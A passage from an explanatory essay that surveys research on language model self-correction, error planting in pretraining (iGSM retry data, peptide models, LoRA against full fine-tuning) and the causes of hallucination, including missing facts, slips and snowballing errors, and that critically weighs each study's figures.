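On GSM8K, Gemma explicitly corrected only 1.6% of the altered steps. In 94.5% of cases it carried on to the right answer without mentioning the error. Essential AI's study counts every such recovery as "implicit reflection", but Jia and Mu call it "silent bypass" and conclude that the model's written reasoning didn't determine its answer. If they are right, the model was ignoring its written work rather than checking it. On harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where the model presumably had fewer shortcuts to the answer, the altered step led to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time.

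Silent recovery is also hard to distinguish from spoken recovery. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the recoveries, and the share it labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions, while only the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

Some models without reasoning training do correct themselves if the problem is blatant enough. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a question and began its answer with text about something else. The model stopped and started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The models tested never restarted in 7,892 trials without interference, but their answers were already good, so there was little to correct.

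### Errors that models make themselves

Tests with planted errors can show that a model has an ability it doesn't use, but not how often this happens in practice, because the model would never have made most of these errors itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, mostly in mathematics, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

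Tsui presents this as a lower bound on the errors in its own answer that a model had the knowledge to catch but missed. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, but the simplest explanation is that the model lacked the knowledge to catch them. A researcher can plant an error anywhere, even in a sum that is easy for the model, whereas a model's own errors are concentrated where its knowledge is weakest. Without the two hardest groups of problems in one collection, the models caught slightly more, 10.5% to 12.5%.

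The OLMo 2 checkpoints had more trouble with their own errors too. They corrected at least one in 154 of the 240 combinations, compared with 231 for errors from elsewhere, and the correlation between accuracy and computing power ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 depending on the problem set. The questions were especially hard because the researchers had kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong. Explicit mentions of an error increased more reliably with pretraining (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88) than corrections did, and later checkpoints often still couldn't fix the errors they pointed out.

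As a model gets better at a task, its remaining errors may even become harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that the strong model no longer makes shallow mistakes, so the ones it still makes are deeper.

The three models in Tsui's test had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may well catch more errors. But if a model wouldn't recognize most of its errors wherever they appeared, rereading its own work will catch few of them, and it would need outside information to find the rest. The terminal agents that improved on their first solutions had such information because they could run commands and see the results.

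## Does adding mistakes and corrections to pretraining make models check?

If models skip checking because their training text leaves it out, then adding mistakes and corrections to that text should make them check. Ordinary web text is poorly suited to testing this because nobody knows how many corrections it already contains, so Ye and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on artificial text in which they controlled every sentence.

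The text consists of mathematics problems from iGSM, a program-generated collection in the style of school word problems. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The task is to find how many backpacks Central High has. Arithmetic wraps around at 23, like hours on a clock, so 17 + 13 = 7. This keeps the sums easy, and the problems need no common sense, so the remaining difficulty is doing the steps in a workable order. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

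Ye and colleagues planted exactly this mistake to make retry data, which is training text that follows a wrong step at once with its correction. Before each step, their program inserts, with a fixed probability called the retry rate, a quantity that the solver can't calculate yet, and then a special BACK token. It repeats the draw after each insertion, so several errors can come in a row. Simplified, one solution with a retry rate of 0.5 begins like this:

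> School daypacks in each dance studio: 17. School daypacks in each film studio: BACK. Messenger backpacks in each film studio: 13. Classrooms at Central High: BACK. Backpacks at Central High: BACK. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7.

With a retry rate of *r*, the average number of planted errors per step is

$$\sum_{k\geq 1} r^{k} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

which comes to one error for every four steps at a rate of 0.2 and one for every step at 0.5.

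All the models in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so any advantage from retry data can't come from extra text. Errors take up space, so the models given retry data trained on fewer problems than the model given error-free solutions. In the easier of two problem sets, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the test problems up to 23. Every model solved nearly all the problems of the lengths it had trained on, so the differences appear on the longer ones. The table gives accuracy on problems with 23 operations, both when the facts came first and when the question did. "Masked" means that training did not penalize the model for failing to predict the planted errors.

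| Retry rate | Facts first | Facts first, masked | Question first | Question first, masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | – | 90.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Accuracy rose from about 78% to about 94% or 95% when the pretraining text had as many planted errors as steps. On the harder set, where the longest test problems needed 32 operations, it rose from about 85% to about 94%.

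### Why the errors did not breed more errors

This result seems strange at first because a model trained on text full of mistakes should learn to copy them, as *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* warned.

The models mostly avoided this because the planted errors were scattered. At a retry rate of 0.2, four out of five steps begin correctly, and the errors in the rest are spread over many wrong quantities. Even at 0.5, if two quantities would be right at some point and eight would be wrong, each right one has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that chooses likely continuations will choose a right one. Models trained at a rate of 0.2 used BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, although a 12-step solution in their training text contained about three planted errors. Models trained at 0.5 used it two to four times. Their correct solutions also contained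 almost no unnecessary calculations.

Masking changes the loss so that it skips the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\leq t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 when the next token belongs to a planted error and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the error and learns to write BACK after it, but it never learns to write the error itself. As the table shows, masking helped in some cases and hurt in others. It reduced retries at the highest rate, but Ye and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary.

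Real mistakes are less scattered than these. If many writers make the same mistake at the same point, it could become the most likely continuation, and masking might then matter much more.

Real text also rarely comes with its errors labelled, so Ye and colleagues tried a substitute that requires no understanding of the problem. They took a correct solution, copied a quantity from a later step to an earlier point, and put BACK after it. At a retry rate of 0.1, this raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems with the facts first to 90.1%, almost the same as the 90.6% from genuine errors. Inserting any quantity from the problem that had not yet appeared in the solution worked less well.

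Inserting later steps as fake mistakes lowers accuracy when done too often, which did not happen with genuine errors. At a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.1%, compared with 77.7% from error-free text. Some quantities from later steps could already have been calculated at the earlier point, so the text marks some correct steps as mistakes. With enough of these, the model presumably learns to abandon correct steps.

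### Noticing an error is easier than fixing it

Models trained only on correct solutions could already, in a sense, distinguish good steps from bad ones. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be calculated next. The probe required only a tiny change to the model and was right 99% of the time across all quantities.

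However, the probe caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. The 99% figure includes many easy judgements, whereas the mistakes are all cases the model has just misjudged. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model still makes the mistakes the probe catches because the missing inputs become apparent only after the model has named the quantity and started calculating it.

Ye and colleagues then used the probe in a procedure they call "retry upon regret". Whenever the probe detected an error, the software deleted the step and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems from 78% to only 80%, compared with about 94% or 95% for pretraining on retry data. A perfect detector would have helped much more, so missed errors and false alarms account for some of the shortfall. But the procedure can also only find a better step by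 trying again at random. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill from detecting them, because the model has to change the calculation that produced the error.

The gain from retry data may also come from avoiding errors, which involves less checking than fixing them. Every BACK in the training text marks a quantity that can't come next, which a correct solution never does. A model could use this information to choose better steps in the first place. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fixing errors and how much from avoiding them.

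*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that avoidance can account for most of it. Zhang and colleagues trained models to read peptides (short proteins) from the measurements of a mass spectrometer. The models write in an alphabet of 20 amino acids, in which they can't express "that was wrong". Zhang and colleagues therefore added a "reflect" token, planted wrong amino acids in the training sequences, and followed each with the token and the right amino acid. Some of the errors were random, and others were amino acids from later in the same sequence, much like the easily generated errors in iGSM. Zhang and colleagues also masked the errors, which Ye and colleagues had found unnecessary.

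The model got the whole peptide right about 60% of the time when 90% of its training sequences contained errors, compared with about 52% after ordinary pretraining (averaged over nine species). But it used the reflect token in only 4.5% of its outputs. About 13% of those reflections corrected an error, and about two-thirds repeated the original amino acid. If each of these outputs contained one reflection, the model corrected itself in about 6 outputs per 1,000, while it got about 80 more per 1,000 right than after ordinary pretraining. Visible correction can therefore explain only a small part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also credit the constantly changing errors with stopping the model from memorizing its training sequences, which would help even if it never reflected.

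They also took ten outputs in which the model had missed an error and inserted the reflect token themselves at the right place. The model corrected two of the ten, so it usually couldn't fix an error even when they had flagged it.

### Does the habit have to be learned early?

Ye and colleagues advise developers to put corrections into pretraining and strongly discourage leaving them for fine-tuning. Their main evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small addition to them:

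$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, *B* might be 1,000 by 8 and *A* might be 8 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The 8 is called the rank, and a higher rank allows a larger change.

A model pretrained on error-free solutions scored 77.7% on the 23-operation problems with the facts first. LoRA finetuning on plenty of retry data, with a retry rate of 0.2, lowered this to 63.3% at the lowest rank and raised it to 78.8% at the highest. Masking the errors helped considerably at low ranks, but the best result with masking was still only 79.3%.

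Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, reached 88.3%. That undercuts the advice somewhat, because this model learned to correct mistakes only after its error-free pretraining had ended. However, it needed as many tokens of retry data as it had processed in all of pretraining. Ye and colleagues reasonably call this continued pretraining, and it did no better than training on retry data from the start for the same total number of tokens. The experiment shows that learning to correct took a large change to the model, but not that the change had to come early.

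The peptide models fit the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues added the planted errors only in fine-tuning, the model never produced the reflect token. The share of peptides it got right changed by less than one percentage point in eight of the nine species.

Models trained on web text seem to behave differently. Tsui removed about three-quarters of Llama-3.1-8B's self-correction blind spot with only 5,306 reasoning traces. McKenzie and colleagues used LoRA to train the same model on examples that began off-topic, admitted the mistake and then answered the question. The larger the share of such examples, the more often the model stopped and tried again.

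One explanation is that web text already contains some corrections. In forum posts, people write "Wait, that's not right" and change course, so fine-tuning a model trained on millions of these posts only has to make corrections more common. The error-free iGSM solutions and the peptide sequences contain no corrections, so models trained on them had to learn to make corrections from scratch. This would also explain why the OLMo 2 checkpoints could sometimes recover from errors before any post-training.

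But *RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It repeated the retry experiment on OpenCoder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters already pretrained on large collections of code. The model had to turn questions into database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 examples, and the researchers planted errors by copying later steps into earlier positions. Full training gave 54.7% accuracy on the error-free steps and 58.7% on the version with errors. LoRA on the version with errors did worse than either at every rank, from 11.7% at the lowest to 50.1% at best.

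LoRA's poor result here suggests that exposure to human-written text isn't enough to make light fine-tuning work, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 54.7% came from full training, so LoRA may have failed to learn the query task itself, whatever it learned about corrections. The researchers also marked corrections with a new BACK token, which OpenCoder had never seen, whereas Llama had seen "Wait" many times.

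Raczkowska and colleagues offer two signs that OpenCoder did learn to correct itself under full training. Even before the retry training, a probe could distinguish planted errors from correct steps with 82% accuracy, which suggests that the model already had some of the ability. After the training, the model was less confident in the tokens before BACK than in those after it. This second sign is weak because a model that merely imitated the data would show the same difference. The researchers had chosen the errors at random from several later steps, which made them harder to predict than the corrections.

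Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against the explanation in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three web-trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to recognize planted errors very well but often missed the ones a model makes by itself. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the others.

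The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the error generator could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of the models' real errors. Wu and colleagues think planted errors differ from real ones in their context, since a model makes a particular error at a point where its own predictions favor that error. They had also suspected that checking multiplication might be as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where anyone can check a move against the rules. On Sudoku, the method gave gains of about 10 percentage points for two of the three models and none for the third. On multiplication, the gains were under 5 points.

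Even when a model recognized an error, it often didn't correct it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. Sometimes it wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong number. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model tried again more often, but the share of new attempts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

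Light fine-tuning of a web-trained model therefore seems to teach it to stop and reconsider, while its ability to find a better answer changes much less. That fits the idea that web text supplies the habit in a weak form, but doesn't prove it, because the iGSM and peptide models also differ from Llama in size and in the amount and variety of their training text. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would pretrain two models on the same web text, with the corrections removed for one of them, and then give both the same light fine-tuning.

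### Writing thoughts into ordinary documents

Planting errors works best where a program can determine the right answer, which isn't possible for most web text. Other researchers have instead added reasoning to ordinary documents. Most of this work aims at reasoning in general, but Gandhi and colleagues rewrote mathematics pages specifically to include verification and backtracking, for training before reinforcement learning.

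*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* uses the simplest method. A model writes out an expert's thoughts about the difficult parts of a document, and these are added to the end of the document for training. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the thoughts and one without. The model trained without thoughts saw about three times as many documents, because the thoughts take up tokens, but it solved 19.2% of the word problems in GSM8K, compared with 50.1% for the model trained with thoughts.

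The difference grew after both models were fine-tuned on Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of reasoning traces full of correction markers. The model pretrained with thoughts then scored 35.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and the other scored 1.0%. So what a model reads early can greatly affect how much it gains from later examples. Models that had already read a lot of reasoning had less to gain. Adding the thoughts in mid-training raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 5.8% to 18.6% on the same competition, and that of a Qwen model with 7 billion from 50.5% to 57.5%.

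These scores measure answers, and the study did not test whether the models checked them. The thoughts came from reasoning models, so they probably contain a lot of rechecking, but they also contain explanations and worked steps that could raise the scores on their own. The threefold gain in data efficiency does not count the text used to train Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the thoughts.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) cut each web page into equal pieces. At each cut, they inserted an explanation, written by Llama 3.1 8B, of how the next piece follows from what came before. With 32 explanations, a page became a very long "megadoc". A small model trained on these predicted ordinary web text as well as one trained on 1.8 times as many real pages.

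But little of that gain depends on reasoning. Adding 32 rewordings of each page as separate documents already gave a factor of 1.48, and joining the rewordings into one long document gave 1.64. The explanations also lead to a continuation that is already fixed, so there is no reason for them to include a wrong step. Kim and colleagues measured prediction loss and accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks. They did not measure checking, and nothing in the method is likely to teach it.

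*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar method in mid-training. A larger model inserted thoughts between passages of web text, and Llama-3-8B learned to predict both the thoughts and the text. Llama then went through a stage of reinforcement learning, where it wrote its own thoughts and earned a reward when its continuation matched the original text. After a final round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it averaged 38.4% on five benchmarks. With the same final round, it averaged 16.5% after mid-training on the raw text and 12.0% with no mid-training.

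Imitating the thoughts did nothing good for a stronger model. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 59.0% to 42.9% after that stage, though raw text hurt it too, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to 59.5%. (These are the averages of the five published scores. The averages printed in the paper are lower but follow the same pattern.)

Tan and colleagues had so far measured only the answers. They then trained the Llama model to write a short critique after each answer, ending in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which let them measure checking directly. They used these verdicts to choose among eight answers to each question. After the model had imitated a larger model's critiques, the choice was worse than a random pick on two of five benchmarks. Once it had also imitated critiques of its answers to mathematics problems, the choice beat a random pick on all five. A last stage rewarded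 the model for correct verdicts, and the advantage grew on four of the five.

The final model caught 80.6% of its wrong answers on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but only 45.3% on the much easier GSM8K. The first figure alone is limited evidence that the model could check its work, because about 80% of its OlympiadBench answers were wrong, and marking every answer "incorrect" would have caught them all. But using the verdicts to choose among answers to the same question raised accuracy from 20.2% to 26.0%, so they reflected more than the question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions outside the model's training, the verdicts were no better than chance.

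The critiques were most reliable when they tested an answer instead of solving the problem again. In one case, the model put its value of *x* back into the equation and found that the equation didn't hold. But in another, it repeated its calculation of a remainder, got the same wrong answer of 13, and marked it correct.

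## Does the omission explain hallucination?

Rereading sometimes catches a miscalculated remainder, but no amount of rereading will produce a stranger's birthday. Whether missing checks explain hallucination therefore depends on the kind of false statement. Three kinds matter here:

1. Missing facts. The model makes up something it never learned, as DeepSeek-V3 probably did when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.
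2. Slips. The model makes an error that it had the knowledge to catch. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, according to Kalai and colleagues. It contains one.
3. Defended errors. The model makes an early mistake and then supports it with more false claims. GPT-4 once denied that 9,677 is a prime number and offered 13 × 745 = 9,677 as proof. (The product is actually 9,685.)

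Models also repeat misconceptions that their training text states as true, but the omission doesn't explain those errors.

### Facts the model never learned

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, will make errors even if its training text contains none. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text, but it would then be bad at predicting text in general, which is what pretraining rewards.

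The proof links writing true statements to recognizing them. Suppose someone gives a model a test made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of random plausible errors, and the model has to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. They then show that

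$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of the "Is-It-Valid" test that the model gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often such statements appear in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the two amounts differed, the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

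The intuition is that a model that reliably writes true statements must give them higher probability than false ones, and those probabilities could be used to pass the test. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If the model can't tell right dates from wrong ones, it gets about half the test wrong, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes are false.

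Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are like this from the facts that training text mentions exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then after removing one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. A new birthday question of the same sort therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the model has never read. This method of using facts seen once to estimate how many were never seen goes back to Alan Turing.

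A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound is

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of statements that appear once, *N* is the number of training statements, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers per question. With 100 million birthday statements, 20% becomes about 18%, minus δ.

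This counts against the omission hypothesis as an explanation of missing facts. The proof assumes only that the text is true, so the bound would hold even if authors printed every check they made.

Looking up the birthday or stating doubt, both of which count as checking, would still prevent a false answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

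More doubt in the training text would lower the theorem's bound, because statements such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" don't count towards the facts seen once. But the model would learn from them how often writers don't know a birthday. A writer's ignorance is weak evidence of which birthdays the model itself has learned. To learn that, a model presumably needs training on its own right and wrong answers, which finished text can't provide.

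Older models show how base models behave when a fact is missing. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) had models continue a list that began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", a person who doesn't exist. The Pythia models they tested differ in size but share the same training text. None of them abstained. The smallest mostly repeated themselves, and invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

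The same change occurred within a single model during pretraining. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated the same items early on, and later it gave more true answers and more false ones.

Published lists almost never break off to say that the artist is imaginary, and this omission probably contributes to hallucination. But the prompt also asserted that 25 such manga exist, and a good predictor of text would continue as if they did. Ivgi and colleagues also gave models examples of abstaining, but the models kept inventing answers, so a few examples were not enough.

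### Familiar names

Current assistants often decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A set of "can't answer" features is active for any question and leads the model to respond that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature becomes active and suppresses the default, so the model answers. "Michael Batkin" is an unknown name, so the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers tested this account by artificially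 activating the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model consistently answered that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Recognizing the name switches off the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer.

This is a different failure from the one in the omission hypothesis. The model has something like a check that runs before it writes anything, but the check tests whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the answer. A researcher's name may appear on hundreds of web pages that never mention a birthday, so a question about that birthday could easily pass the check. More examples of authors correcting themselves wouldn't obviously fix this. Anthropic attributes the habit of declining questions to specific training against hallucination, which also suggests that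 a model can learn a check that finished text rarely shows.

Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and the company traced this mechanism in one model from 2024. The mechanism explains some hallucinations about half-familiar people, but nobody knows what share of all hallucinations those are.

### Slips on facts the model knows

A DeepSeek model can miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters, not because it lacks knowledge. The company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by spelling out the word and checking whether each letter was a D. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show that some errors come from a poor model of the task. Here, writing out the steps fixed the error without any need to look up a source.

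In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate slips from missing facts and compare how common they are in the working of two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the reasoning version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They sampled 2,500 problems from a dataset they also used for mathematics training. Whenever a final answer was wrong, they used a much larger Qwen model to look for the false step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a standalone question and put it to the small model.

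In nearly 70% of the hallucinations, the small model answered the separate question correctly, so it had the information it needed. The reasoning version lacked very few facts but still made many of these errors. The 70% figure probably wouldn't hold for questions about obscure people, since mathematics problems rely on facts that most models have learned. It also depends on the larger model finding the right step.

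Because the model has usually learned the fact, its other attempts at the same problem can expose the error. Hu, Hu and colleagues used this in reinforcement learning by giving more credit to steps that agreed with the model's other attempts. The average score across mathematics and hallucination tests rose by only 1.8% over their baseline. When the model hasn't learned the fact, disagreement between attempts can reveal that an answer is a guess but can't supply the right one.

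Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran a similar test on larger models and varied how much the models thought before answering. Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who made major contributions "but did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. The researchers separately asked each model about the deciding fact for each scientist. The models had no access to search.

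The table divides each model's wrong answers according to whether it had answered both separate questions correctly. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong answers | Knew both facts | Missed at least one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 699 (23.9%) | 424 | 275 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 182 (6.2%) | 66 | 116 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 1,089 (37.2%) | 600 | 489 |
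| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 309 (10.6%) | 140 | 169 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 344 (11.8%) | 198 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 300 (10.3%) | 159 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 73 (2.5%) | 57 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 92 (3.1%) | 74 | 18 |

(Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.)

Between 36% and 80% of the errors were slips in the sense used here. If a lack of checking causes slips, more thinking should remove a larger share of them than of errors from missing facts. This held for Claude, whose slips fell by 84% and other errors by 58%, and less strongly for DeepSeek, at 77% and 65%. But GPT-5.2 still made four-fifths of its slips, and Gemini made more than before. The study also didn't measure how much of the extra thinking went into rechecking.

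The boundary between slips and missing facts also depends on how much the model thinks. Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs with low thinking and 86% with high thinking, so some facts that seem to be missing are only hard to recall.

Hu, Tong and colleagues have their own explanation for the slips, which also blames pretraining text but for a different reason. They argue that models follow associations that are frequent in the text even where the question rules them out. If someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, because text so often connects short distances with walking. In simplified notation, their theorem states that

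$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{right}}}$$

where each π is how often the text contains the association that leads to that answer, and each *c* is how strongly the model favors the answer once it follows that association. So if text connects distance with walking far more often than it connects car washes with cars, the wrong answer wins.

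The theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which is a big assumption, since the words "car wash" ought to change it. The researchers also couldn't measure the frequencies, because the developers don't publish their training text. When they used fame as a rough substitute, the result was the opposite of what the theory predicts. With low thinking, Claude erred on 17.4% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous and on 34.2% when the wrong scientist wasn't. The researchers suggest that particular associations matter more than general fame, which is possible but untested.

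If they are right, these mistakes come from what text repeats, not from what it leaves out. A check could still catch them, whatever their cause. For example, someone who reads "walk to the car wash" and pictures arriving without a car will see the problem.

A second part of TrapQA doesn't depend on obscure facts. It consists of 500 everyday choices, such as whether to tow a trailer to its brake inspection or walk there without it, and each question contains all the information the models needed. Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT-5.2 got 44, Claude got 81, and DeepSeek without reasoning got 182.

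Slips can be hard to detect from a model's uncertainty. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether signs of uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B could identify its wrong answers about scientists. One method they tested was SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model and was the basis for Hu, Hu and colleagues' consistency scores. It scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SelfCheckGPT relies on the model's answers disagreeing, but many of these errors were confident. A method that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.987.

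### Errors the model goes on to defend

The example of 9,677 comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. The models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

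Every wrong answer came with a justification. Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They use the term "snowballing" for when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes it otherwise wouldn't make.

They argue that a model answers before doing any working because it copies people, who usually give a yes or no before their reasons. The model can do only limited computation before each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime. They add that once it has written "No", the text most likely to follow is a reason for "No".

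The second part is a specific case of the omission hypothesis. Errors that a model goes on to defend fit that hypothesis better than slips or missing facts do, because finished text rarely contains a "No" that the writer then takes back. Zhang and colleagues proposed a matching remedy, fine-tuning models on wrong solutions followed by "Sorry, that was incorrect" and the right solution.

Yet the fix they tested contained no corrections. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question so that the working came before the answer. Errors disappeared on the questions about senators, and fell to at most 10% on those about primes and 30% on those about flights. Most of the errors had therefore come from answering too early. Text that puts the conclusion first contributes to that, but here a model needs the working rather than a record of someone noticing a mistake. In about 95% of the cases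 where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject separately.

The 67% and 87% figures may overstate how often the models recognized their errors. The correct reply about an extracted claim was always negative, such as that 13 is not a factor or that a flight does not exist, so a model that tended to say "no" would appear to recognize its errors. GPT-4 had this tendency on at least the prime number questions, where "No" was the wrong answer being tested for.

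*MM-Snowball* (2026) examines what happens to a false claim over a longer conversation about a picture. The third question presupposes something that isn't in the picture, and later questions ask the model to explain it or compare it with other things. Models tended to stay consistent with the conversation and disregard the picture. This may partly reflect a tendency not to contradict the user, who introduced the falsehood.

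*MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical models, comes closer to separating a model's first error from its later defense of that error. When the test withheld evidence or supplied it late, the main effect was that models became more likely to keep unsupported claims and reuse them in later diagnostic reasoning, rather than to make more of them in the first place. Evidence that openly contradicted a claim sometimes made the models more cautious but didn't reliably stop them from reusing it, so showing a model that a claim is wrong may not be enough to make it revisit the claim.

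False claims can also spread between models. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed them through a four-stage chain in which each agent worked from the previous agent's text. A claim might start as a bare number and end as part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the false claims fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain, and 23.7% of them passed every check.

Each agent in this chain read another agent's text, so the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured can't be the main explanation. The claims became harder to check because later agents had worked the numbers into a narrative. Moving the same checking tools from the end of the chain to the points between stages cut the share of false claims that survived by 42.2 percentage points. The first checkpoint caught 75.4% of the false claims, while they were still numbers that software could compare with reference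 values. If the same holds inside a single long answer, a model that checks only at the end will do worse than one that checks as it goes, even if both check equally well.

### Do models that check more hallucinate less?

If missing checks caused most hallucinations, models trained to check should hallucinate far less. Early results from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were disappointing. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI (2025) wrote that such models learn to "recognize their mistakes" through reinforcement learning, and reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table compares the two with the earlier reasoning model o1. The last column assumes that the models declined to answer the remaining questions.

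| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

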